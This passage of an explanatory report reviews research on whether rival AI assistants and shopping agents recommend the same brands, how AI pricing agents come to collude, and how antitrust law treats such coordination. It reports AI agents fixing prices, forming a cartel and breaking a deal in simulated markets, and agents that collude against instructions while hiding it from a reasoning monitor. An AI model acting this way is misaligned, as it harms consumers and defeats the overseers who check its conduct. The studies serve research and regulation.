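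Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops AI brand intelligence tools, and states that the company had no influence on the research. Such a company benefits if people think AI recommendations are worth measuring, but whether it benefits from a finding that assistants agree is less clear.

In both months, the recommendations of GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which ran without search, matched each other more than either's matched Perplexity's. Perhaps GPT-5.2 and Gemini had learned similar preferences from similar text, while Perplexity's search results sometimes led it to other brands. Perplexity's recommendations were about as consistent with each other as GPT-5.2's were, so the difference was not simply due to Perplexity being more erratic. But the three systems differ in more than search, and Żatuchin did not test any of them both with and without it.

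### Products and sources in single answers

Most people see a single answer rather than the most common result of five. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared single answers in early September 2026, using 117 shopping questions that people had typed into chatbots. They submitted each question three times to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and to Google Search, which showed an AI Overview in 38% of searches. All requests came from the Netherlands.

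The assistants' answers could differ a lot. When asked which phone had the best camera, Google's AI Overview named the Oppo Find X9 Ultra, while ChatGPT picked the iPhone 17 Pro Max. ChatGPT also expressed a preference in the first person far more often, in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Two assistants could therefore list the same phones and still leave users with different ideas of which to buy.

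The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the websites displayed as sources for the same question. The developer versions are those programmers use.

| Answers compared | Overlap in source websites |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews, asked twice | 45.9% |
| Gemini, asked twice | 29.8% |
| ChatGPT, asked twice | 26.0% |
| Gemini and its developer version | 14.8% |
| ChatGPT and its developer version | 12.0% |
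| Gemini and AI Overviews | 9.8% |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 5.4% |
| ChatGPT and AI Overviews | 5.2% |

ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated their own sources about five times as much as they shared sources with each other, so random variation can't explain why the two assistants tend to display different websites.

However, Gemini and AI Overviews, which both come from Google, shared less than 10% of their sources. The low figure for ChatGPT and Gemini is therefore weak evidence that they have different search suppliers.

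### When an assistant disagrees with itself

For products, as opposed to sources, the assistants are difficult to compare because ChatGPT's recommendations are inconsistent. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question, the two sets of products ChatGPT recommended had an average overlap of 0.178. This was not significantly different from its overlap with AI Overviews. Gemini and AI Overviews were more consistent, at 0.287 and 0.421, and each system's answers overlapped more with each other than with the other systems' answers.

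Suppose an assistant recommends five bicycle locks, chosen at random each time from the same 18 suitable ones. Two of its answers will have an average overlap of about 0.17. If a rival licenses the same assistant and sells it under another name, the average overlap between the two products' answers will also be about 0.17, although they are the same system. Someone who expected copies to score close to 1 would wrongly conclude that the two vendors had reached their advice independently.

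A low overlap between vendors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much each assistant's own recommendations overlap when it is asked the same question again. If the two figures are about the same, as they were for ChatGPT and AI Overviews, the comparison can't show whether the vendors' underlying preferences differ. Each assistant's own variation could explain the low overlap, but two assistants could also choose from different sets of products and happen to get a similar score.

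The product figures are also too low, because the researchers' method counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. This could affect comparisons between vendors more than comparisons between repeated runs of one assistant, if each vendor's assistant tends to name products in its own way.

### How both kinds of result can be true

In the earlier example, two independent assistants each recommend the same well-known lock 70% of the time, and their single answers match 52% of the time. If a researcher asks each assistant hundreds of times and compares the lock each names most often, those locks will match every time. Żatuchin's method is closer to comparing the most frequent answers, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' method is closer to comparing single answers.

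The studies also counted different things. Two assistants that recommend different Samsung phones agree on the brand but not the product. Żatuchin's question about payment processors has a handful of famous answers, whereas dozens of current models could answer a question about phones or laptops.

Agreement also seems strongest at the top of the market. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested how recommendations from GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed with the kind of buyer asking, such as a solo founder or a vice-president at a large company. The researchers work at Unusual, another company with a business interest in how AI recommends brands. Recommendations of market leaders were about 80% consistent from one buyer to the next, while up to 75% of the mid-sized brands changed.

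Jack and colleagues also cite related work in which the sets of recommended brands had an overlap of about 0.35 between OpenAI and Anthropic and about 0.55 within one vendor, a gap of 0.20. Changing the buyer lowered the overlap by 0.12 to 0.20, so it could alter the recommendations about as much as switching vendors. If a test gives ChatGPT one customer's history and Claude another's, researchers could mistake a difference between customers for a difference between companies.

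### Consumer products and developer access

Researchers often use an application programming interface (API), which lets software use a vendor's model directly, because it is easier to send thousands of questions that way than through the consumer app. An API also gives them more control over the model and its settings. Consumers get whatever combination of model, search tools and instructions the vendor has chosen for its app.

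Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested whether this matters by sending each question to the developer version a fraction of a second after capturing the consumer version's answer. The 12.0% and 14.8% overlaps in the table are far lower than the overlap between answers from the same version. In 61% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43% of the Gemini pairs, the two versions shared no source websites.

Gemini's developer version was 44 percentage points more likely than the consumer version to display YouTube as a source and 29 points more likely to display Reddit. ChatGPT's developer version displayed manufacturers such as Nvidia more often and technology magazines less often. The researchers could not confirm which model the logged-out ChatGPT used, so the differences could come from the model, the search settings or something else.

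This limits Żatuchin's result, which came entirely from developer access. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had no search tool in that test, whereas the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini showed sources in about 79% of their answers to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. The 74.0% agreement between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is therefore some evidence of what the two models had learned, but may be a poor guide to how often the two apps agree.

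### Famous names

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) examined which names different models recommend most often. In March 2025 they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now old, 207 questions on each of ten topics. The questions reflected the concerns of different customers, such as those with little money or an interest in the environment. The researchers extracted the first five recommendations from each answer. The table shows the name each model included most often and the share of its answers that included it.

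| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla (91%) | Tesla (92%) | Tesla (89%) |
| Smartphones | Samsung (91%) | Samsung (97%) | Samsung (100%) |
| Hotel chains | Marriott (64%) | Marriott (77%) | Marriott (43%) |
| Universities | Stanford (85%) | Stanford (64%) | Stanford (48%) |
| Travel destinations | US (33%) | US (49%) | US (32%) |
| Laptops | Lenovo (70%) | Dell (85%) | Dell (82%) |
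| Running shoes | Brooks (70%) | Nike (86%) | Nike (72%) |
| Telecoms | Verizon (88%) | T-Mobile (93%) | Verizon (86%) |
| Wine countries | France (90%) | US (86%) | France (100%) |
| Weekend cities | Asheville (31%) | Portland (28%) | Paris (51%) |

All three models had the same favourite on five topics, and at least two did on nine. But how often someone seeking a second opinion would get the shared favourite from every model varies widely by topic. If the models' answers to a given question were independent, all three would include Tesla about 74% of the time, Marriott 21% and the United States as a travel destination 5%.

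These favourites are evidence that the models' recommendations are alike, but weak evidence of why. Tesla and Samsung are prominent everywhere, so both names would probably appear often even in quite different training texts. The models' geographical leanings are a little more informative. GPT and Gemini favoured American names over European ones on all eight topics that the researchers analysed by region. DeepSeek, from a Chinese company, did so on seven, though often less strongly, and favoured European cities for weekend trips. The shared lean could come from similar English-language training text, or from the test itself, because the researchers asked every question in English.

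In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) removed most of the legitimate reasons for models to recommend the same product. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same price, star rating, number of reviews and ingredient description. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. A model choosing at random would pick the real brand 10% of the time. All three models picked it in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese.

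The preference must have come from the models, since the lists gave them no other basis for choosing. But each list had only one familiar name, so the test can't show whether rival models would pick the same brand from several famous ones. Many careful shoppers would also choose the known brand if everything else were equal.

The agreement broke down when the products differed slightly. When an invented brand had the smallest advantage in star rating that Chu and Hou tested, GPT chose it 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude 22%. If the models chose independently and always picked either that brand or the real one, GPT and Gemini would agree 78% of the time, and GPT and Claude 26%. The models differed even more when Chu and Hou added aggressive, made-up claims of clinical evidence for the invented brand. Gemini then chose it 100% of the time, GPT 92.5% and Claude 8.8%. Claude models also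 resisted persuasion better than Google's in the drug-advertising test.

### Shopping agents that see the same products

A shopping agent chooses a product for its user and may buy it, so the user might never see the alternatives. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to compare agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent saw the same eight products, randomly arranged in two rows of four, and had to choose one for a typical person.

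The agents often chose differently. Claude bought one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT and Gemini each bought it about 25% of the time. But they could still neglect the same products. In the stapler test, Amazon Basics and Arrow got no sales. A seller that every agent ignores doesn't benefit when the agents choose different competitors.

All three agents favoured the top row of the page, but GPT also favoured the first column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the two on the right. The researchers' estimates imply that, if all eight products were identical, GPT would choose the one at the top left about 37% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude and 13% for Gemini. Although GPT and Claude both favour the top row, they would choose the same position about 14% of the time, hardly more than the 12.5% expected if position had no effect.

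The agents in this experiment disagreed even though they had exactly the same catalogue. An error in a catalogue from a shared supplier could still push many agents the same way. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) covers 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of the models, a higher product rating raised the chance of selection by between 30 and 80 percentage points. If a shop sent every agent an inflated rating for one lock, most of them would probably choose that lock more often, even if they still disagreed about the rest.

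Any such measurement can go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products.

### With and without search

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested the same models with search on and off, a comparison missing from Żatuchin's study. They put 80 Italian questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's sonar through developer access. They repeated each question ten times in each setting, with and without a description of the buyer, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

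All three systems favoured popular brands. With web search on, they mentioned the most popular fifth of brands between 1.4 and 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Across the whole study, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 with web search off and 0.89 more with it on. The difference is negligible, so search results neither caused nor corrected the bias. This result is less certain for Gemini, which searched the web in only 44% of its answers when it had the option.

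Assistants can all lean towards popular brands and still choose different ones. Search could change which famous brand comes first without helping obscure ones, which would reconcile this result with Żatuchin's finding that Perplexity often had a different top brand. Monaco and colleagues found that two answers to the same question named more similar brands when the system had used more similar search queries.

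A further experiment tested the effect of the name alone. Four models, the original three and DeepSeek-V3.2, read five product pages with search off and ranked them from 1 to 5, with 1 the best. One page carried either its real brand and product names or invented ones, and the rest of its text was identical. Its average rank was 3.21 with the real names and 3.65 with the invented ones, and all four models favoured the real names. More popular real brands did no better than less popular ones, which suggests that being known at all mattered more here than being famous.

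The models could not search and the rest of the text was identical, so the advantage must come from something they had learned in training. This doesn't show that the vendors trained on the same data, because separate collections of Italian web pages would all mention real brands and omit invented ones.

A learned preference can also influence what an assistant finds when it does search. Monaco and colleagues checked which brands appeared in GPT's first search queries, before it had received any results. Among the travel brands that GPT went on to mention, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were already in its first queries, compared with 7% in the least popular fifth. In insurance the figures were 8% and 1%. Two assistants that use different search engines could therefore find the same brands because their models had learned to look for them.

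## How rival assistants could coordinate

Assistants can favour the same brands because they learned from similar text, even if their vendors ignore each other. Rivals coordinate when one's behaviour depends on what the other does or is expected to do. Most experiments on coordination concern prices, which are easier to observe and score than advice.

### An agreement between vendors

Suppose two assistant vendors earn commission on hotel bookings and agree to stop recommending hotels that pay less than 15%. They need to communicate, profit from the deal and be able to catch each other cheating. Companies can easily communicate, and commissions or advertising can make the deal profitable.

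Catching a cheat is harder because an assistant can give different recommendations each time it is asked the same question. One answer that names a low-commission hotel would prove little. Each vendor can question the other's assistant as often as it likes, but it might need hundreds of answers to spot a change.

AI agents can also make deals themselves. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. They bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. In an earlier Andon Labs test, which Futurism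 reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with rival agents and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

Models from different vendors can therefore make a deal if they have a way to communicate, though they may not keep it. A shopping agent that can send emails has such a channel, but an assistant that only answers its user's questions does not.

### An arrangement through a common supplier

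In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, rivals coordinate through a shared supplier or customer. If a supplier sells the same hotel rankings to two vendors, their assistants will agree, but the vendors have not coordinated. They would be coordinating if the supplier told each that the other was willing to drop low-commission hotels, and each dropped them because it expected the other to do the same.

The supplier could also link the vendors by using one vendor's confidential booking data to decide what the other recommends. Neither vendor would need to see the other's data.

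A hub-and-spoke arrangement requires a common supplier and an understanding shared among the vendors. Some assistants already have a common supplier. The company adMarketplace, for instance, selects advertisements for several small chatbots. Evidence of a shared understanding would be in contracts, messages and the supplier's use of data, since the assistants' recommendations could look the same without one.

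### Systems that learn to respond to each other

Rivals can keep prices high without exchanging a word if each expects the other to answer a price cut with one of its own. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $14 that day, but once the rival retaliates, both earn $6 a day from then on. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, calculate how much a shop must value the future to resist undercutting. With these numbers, the threshold is:

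$$\delta = \frac{14-10}{(14-10)+\rho(10-6)}$$

Here *ρ* is the chance that the rival notices the cut. If the rival always notices, the threshold is 0.5, so a shop keeps its price high if it values a dollar tomorrow at 50 cents or more today. If the rival notices only one cut in four, the threshold rises to 0.8.

Coordinating this way requires systems that can observe their rivals, meet them repeatedly and adjust to the resulting profits. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested this in 2020 with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running score of how well each action has worked in each situation. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) recounts that the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts for several rounds. But they needed long, costly training, and competitors could easily exploit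 them.

Fish and colleagues replaced these algorithms with language models, which need no special training to set prices. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent received both agents' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents could not send each other messages.

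In this market, each product cost $1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price alone, was $1.47. A monopolist selling both products would have charged $1.92. Agents averaged $1.69 when their prompt included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. When the prompt instead included a warning not to undermine profitability, they charged more, and their total profits were close to a monopolist's. GPT-5.2 averaged $1.79 with the second prompt in February 2026, so the result was not limited to GPT-4.

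The aim of avoiding a price war seems to have contributed to the higher prices. When the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding one, the agent raised its price by about 4 cents on average. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, but only weakly. Even with the prompt that led to higher prices, a 10-cent cut by one agent was followed by a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next round. The estimates imply that if the first agent kept its price down, the other would eventually lower its price by about 2 cents in total.

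Under the study's demand formula, an agent that cut its price from $1.80 to $1.70 would earn about 9% more at first, and still about 6% more after its rival came down to $1.78, so the rival's response is a mild punishment. When the two agents in a pair had different prompts, the one whose prompt mentioned lower prices did charge less and earn more. Some of the high prices may therefore have occurred because the agents failed to compete, rather than because a threat made competing unprofitable.

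The effect also varies by model. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Average prices were above the competitive level with one prompt and below it with the other.

### What happens when the agents differ

Most of these experiments paired identical agents, but rival companies are likely to use different models, data and goals. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences with a small open model from DeepSeek. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. They told "patient" agents to value future profits and "short-sighted" agents to consider only the current round.

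| Sellers | Average price | Increase over $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
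| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience, data and type of algorithm all lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price.

The percentages understate how much larger groups overcharged, because they compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Under the study's demand formula, it is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Compared with those prices, four agents charged about 23% too much, roughly the same as two, and five charged about 15% too much. Three agents charged exactly what a monopolist with three products would. Larger groups did take longer to settle, and groups of five never settled on a common price.

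The researchers also ran five trials of each main combination with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. This fell to 36% when the agents differed in patience and to 42% when they differed in data, so these differences weakened the effect but did not remove it. The patient pair's price of $2.31 was well above even the monopoly price. The demand formula implies that each seller would earn only about 7% more at that price than under competition, so these agents were not coordinating very skilfully.

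### Why recommendations are different

ChatGPT and Gemini differ in training data, search sources and business model, and these results suggest that such differences make tacit coordination harder. The two assistants also lack some of the conditions present in every pricing experiment.

A pricing agent receives one number from each rival in each round, whereas an assistant normally has no access to what rivals tell their users. Its vendor could collect rival answers, but these vary from one request to the next, and a sample would not show what the rival earned from them. This makes *ρ* low in the formula above.

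The pricing agents also received their profits after every round and carried plans from one round to the next. An assistant that recommends a hotel may never receive data on whether the user booked it, and what it tells one user usually has no effect on its answer to the next. A vendor could change this by training its assistant, or a separate ranking system, on commissions. Tacit coordination is therefore more plausible between vendors' ranking systems than between two chatbots talking to users.

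Vendors may also have less incentive to stop coordinating than shops that fix prices. A shop that cuts its price gains customers because they can see the lower price, but users may not notice that an assistant gives better advice once it stops favouring high-commission hotels. If honest advice wins few customers, each vendor can profit from bad advice whatever its rival does, so vendors don't need to coordinate.

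Coordination could make assistants' recommendations less alike. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), by Lin and colleagues, reports that agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the products between them. *Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, describes a similar experiment with six pairings of models, three of which combined different models. Half the runs without controls ended in severe collusion. Two travel assistants that divided a market this way might each promote a different hotel chain. Their recommendations would then overlap less than before, so an auditor looking only for correlated steering would miss the arrangement.

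### Platforms and sellers that exploit the same weakness

A shopping website and its sellers can push AI agents towards worse products without the agents' vendors coordinating. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, calls this vertical tacit collusion because the website and the sellers are at different levels of the market. The website profits when sellers pay for prominence, and sellers profit when agents choose their products, so both benefit if agents are easily swayed by what they see first.

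The paper tests the idea in a simulation with six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent:

1. The platform decides how far to rank products by quality and how far by the sellers' payments. It also decides which products get badges such as "Top Pick", and whether to add a decoy that makes another product look better.
2. Each seller chooses how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to word its product description.
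3. The agent picks a product at random, with better odds for those that score well. The score depends on quality and price, plus bonuses for position, badges, persuasive wording and decoys.
4. The platform and sellers see their profits and adjust their strategies by Q-learning.

The agent is a formula, not a language model. Affonso set its biases using published tests, including those in which Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents favoured products at the top of the page. The results are averages over 100 simulations of 20,000 rounds each. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price, both on the model's own scale.

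| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When the platform and the sellers both adapted, consumers lost more than twice the 17.4% expected from adding the separate effects. When the platform ranked by quality, good sellers had the most to gain from persuasive descriptions, so their efforts helped consumers. Ranking only by payment let sellers of poor products buy the best positions and then exploit them with persuasive wording. In a separate test with fixed ranking rules, the sellers' tactics helped consumers as long as payments made up no more than about two-thirds of the ranking, but caused a 69.2% loss when the ranking depended only on payment.

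Position bias mattered most, with a loss of 29.4% when it was the agent's only bias. The extra harm from both sides adapting together almost disappeared when Affonso removed all the biases.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the agent's design. The agent gives so little weight to quality that, without any biases, it would choose almost at random. The paper's formula implies a consumer surplus of about 0.14 in that case, lower than the 0.191 consumers got when both sides exploited the biases. The agent does well in the first row only because the platform puts the best product at the top with a badge, and the agent's biases lead it to choose that product. The simulation is better evidence that an agent's results can depend on an honest ranking than that real shoppers would lose 37%.

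Affonso describes the platform and sellers as acting independently. They never communicate, but their learning algorithms take into account the recent average level of payments and persuasive wording, so they can respond to each other indirectly.

Recommendation assistants meet the conditions for this route better than they meet the conditions for tacit coordination. Websites already control what agents see, and experiments show that one rewritten product page can move several models in the same direction. If agents from two vendors both favour the top of the page, a website that sells its top positions will steer both. But the agents' biases differ in other ways, and can change when a vendor updates its model.

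### Where the law draws the line

The legal position depends on more than what the assistants recommend. Suppose two vendors buy the same hotel-ranking service, and both their assistants start to favour hotels that pay high commissions.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Parallel conduct alone does not violate it, even when companies knowingly follow each other. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint alleging parallel conduct must also include facts that suggest an agreement. Courts look for "plus factors", such as private communications between rivals or conduct that would make no business sense unless the others did the same.

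The two vendors would therefore not break this rule just by choosing the same service and getting the same ranking. Their legal risk would be greater if each had signed up on the understanding that the other would too. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices at other cinemas. The Supreme Court held that distributors who went along with the plan, knowing it required joint action, had taken part in a conspiracy. A similar letter from the ranking service could provide the missing evidence of an agreement.

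European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement, instead of facing the risks of competition. The leading case on shared software is *Eturas*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2016. Lithuanian travel agencies used a common online booking system, whose administrator sent them a message about capping discounts at 3% and then changed the software to restrict larger ones. The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. However, agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they objected publicly, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence that they had not, such as regularly giving larger discounts.

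If the ranking service told both vendors that it would now hide low-commission hotels for all its clients, a vendor that read the message and carried on as before could face the same presumption. *Eturas* would be much less useful to a regulator if the service made the change without telling anyone.

RealPage's software recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Keppo and colleagues point out that the settlement targets the use of competitors' nonpublic information. The software may not use this information to recommend rents, and may train on it only once it is at least 12 months old. The settlement also requires RealPage to remove or redesign features that aligned competitors' prices, but it still allows rival landlords to use the same software.

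By analogy, the two vendors could share a ranking program that used public information and each vendor's own data. A program that used one vendor's confidential commission rates to shape the other's recommendations would look more like the practice the settlement restricts. But the settlement binds only RealPage and does not establish how a court would rule on recommendations.

These rules fit vertical tacit collusion poorly, since the harm does not depend on an agreement between rivals. Other competition rules, which do not require an agreement, may still apply to a dominant platform. In 2017, for example, the European Commission fined Google for illegally favoring its own shopping service in search results. None of these laws would help much with a common political lean like the one in the Dutch test, because they protect competition rather than balanced advice.

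### Whether tacit coordination should stay lawful

Supporters of the current rule argue that a business must be free to watch its rivals and respond. A petrol station that matches the price across the road has done nothing wrong, and it is hard to see why using software to match prices should be illegal. In 1962, the antitrust scholar Donald Turner raised the practical objection that a court cannot sensibly order a company to set prices as though it had no competitors. Supporters can also point out that the AI experiments use very simple markets and that, in Keppo and colleagues' tests, ordinary differences between sellers weakened the effect.

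In *Position*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to prove. If AI makes such collusion easy, that reason disappears. They found that agents built on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude even when told not to. They could also steer the agents towards collusion or competition in ways that another language model could not detect from the agents' written reasoning. Investigators who relied on prompts and reasoning might therefore find nothing incriminating. Riemer and colleagues want AI agents to pass behavioural tests before companies can use them for market decisions.

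Software weakens Turner's objection, because a company can change its instructions and test the result. But instructions alone have had mixed results in experiments. Telling GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion brought prices close to cost in most of Keppo and colleagues' tests. A warning reduced prices in Garra's experiment without eliminating the problem, and a written ban made no reliable difference in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues'. Penalties worked better. Garra brought prices close to the competitive level by deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6% with a system that monitored the market and imposed sanctions.

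Officials have begun to put more responsibility on companies without making tacit coordination itself illegal. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in a May 2026 speech, which Fish and colleagues quote, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." California has passed a law that helps plaintiffs bring a collusion case without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

The case for certification is stronger for pricing agents than for assistants that give advice. In a simulated market, a tester can calculate the competitive price and measure how far an agent's prices exceed it. No equivalent figure exists for how often an assistant should recommend a particular hotel, so a certifier would first have to decide what counts as good advice.

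## Why answers alone rarely show the cause of agreement

A regulator who suspects two vendors of coordinating will probably start with their assistants' answers, because contracts, training records and internal messages are private. With enough answers, the regulator can establish that the assistants lean the same way, but rarely why, and collecting more answers often doesn't help.

### One correlation, three possible causes

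Suppose two assistants, A and B, each have a tendency to recommend a certain bicycle lock, which varies from one request to the next. Part of each tendency comes from a signal that reaches both assistants, and the rest is the assistant's own noise:

$$T_A = 0.6\,S + 0.8\,N_A \qquad\qquad T_B = 0.6\,S + 0.8\,N_B$$

*S* is the common signal and *N* is the noise, which is independent for each assistant. *S* and *N* each have a variance of 1, so each tendency does too (0.36 + 0.64). The correlation between the two tendencies is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If *S* and *N* follow bell curves and each assistant names the lock whenever its tendency is above average, the two assistants will match on about 62% of requests, compared with 50% if they were independent.

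These equations don't specify what *S* is. The correlation is 0.36 whether *S* is a ranking that both vendors buy from one supplier or a plan that they agreed between themselves.

A and B may also agree without a common signal. If B's vendor watches A's answers and adjusts its own assistant slightly towards them, so that B's tendency is 0.36 times A's plus noise, the correlation is again 0.36. If the tendencies and noise follow bell curves, all three arrangements give every combination of answers the same probability, so even a million answers would fit them equally well.

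Real answers may contain more clues. If two travel assistants stop recommending any hotel that pays less than 15% commission, the sharp cut-off suggests that somebody applied a rule, but a supplier could have applied it before either vendor saw the list of hotels.

Having the supplier's ranking would narrow down the possible causes. If the ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with each assistant's tendency, it can account for 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) of the 0.36 correlation between the assistants, which leaves 0.11 for something else. But the vendors might have agreed to follow that ranking, in which case the supplier's influence can't be separated from the agreed plan. The law treats such an agreement very differently from two separate decisions to buy the same service.

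### The reflection problem

Economists encountered this problem in studies of schools and neighbourhoods, where members of a group often behave alike. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) distinguishes endogenous effects, in which people respond to what others in the group do, from correlated effects, in which they behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face similar circumstances.

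Manski calls the difficulty of distinguishing the possible causes of agreement the reflection problem, after a person and a mirror image that move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

The mathematics is simple when the same outside pressure acts on the whole group. In the model that Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, analyses, each member responds to the group's average behaviour with strength *β*, and the total change is:

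$$\text{total change} = \frac{\text{direct effect of the outside pressure}}{1-\beta}$$

Suppose fake reviews make five assistants recommend a lock 12 percentage points more often. The answers would show the same rise whether or not the vendors respond to each other. If they ignore each other, *β* is 0 and the direct effect of the reviews is 12 points. If each assistant also shifts by half the group's average change, *β* is 0.5 and the direct effect is only 6 points, because 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12.

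The remedies differ, however. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) gives the example of a school that tutors some of its pupils. The tutoring also helps the rest of the school if pupils respond to each other's achievement, but not if they do similarly well only because they have the same teachers. Likewise, if one of the five vendors removed the fake reviews from its sources, the other four assistants would not change with *β* at 0. With *β* at 0.5, their increase would fall from 12 points to 10.8, even though their own sources had not changed.

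Timing can identify copying only under strong assumptions, even though an assistant that copies another must change its answers after the other does. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that hidden traits can make one person's past behaviour predict a friend's later behaviour even if neither influences the other. Two vendors that buy the same product data could produce this pattern. If one updates its assistant on Mondays and the other on Thursdays, the Thursday assistant will seem to be copying the Monday one.

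Shalizi and Thomas show that the problem can be solved if the analyst can observe the traits that drive the behaviour. For assistants, these traits would include their suppliers, which vendors seldom disclose in full.

Yes-or-no data, such as whether an assistant names a lock, are no easier to interpret. In *Three representations of the Ising model*, Kruis and Maris (2016) prove that a standard model in which a hidden common cause produces the answers is mathematically equivalent to one in which the answers influence each other directly.

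Both are also equivalent to a model in which the answers are independent but the researcher has selected the cases by their result. An auditor could do this by accident, for example by studying only best-sellers. If products usually become best-sellers only when several assistants recommend them, the assistants' recommendations would be correlated in that sample even if they were independent across the whole market.

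*Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) restates the general lesson that separating these causes requires some variation from outside the group. An auditor can create that variation by changing what one assistant receives.

### Bidding agents built on the same model

Researchers know the cause of agreement when they build the agents themselves. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models from 19 developers. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Each model was given three different prompts, which made 60 bidding agents. The agents bid in simulated auctions that the highest bidder won, and they never communicated. Each agent played 200 rounds at each of five levels of randomness.

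Two agents can bid alike just because both see that an order is large. The researchers therefore predicted each agent's bids from the features of the orders, then measured the residual correlation. They did this with three increasingly thorough formulas, called "auditors". The table gives the average correlations at one of the lower randomness settings.

| Auditor | Two agents on the same model | Two agents on different models |
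|---|---|---|
| Uses two of the six order features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| Uses all six | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| Uses all six, with squares and combinations, and predicts only rounds it was not fitted to | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

The correlation between agents on the same model halved as the auditor improved, because much of what looked like a hidden link was a common response to visible features. The size of the excess agreement therefore depends on the baseline, as it did in the tests of question difficulty. Even under the strictest auditor, agents on the same model stayed correlated (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078), while agents on different models did not.

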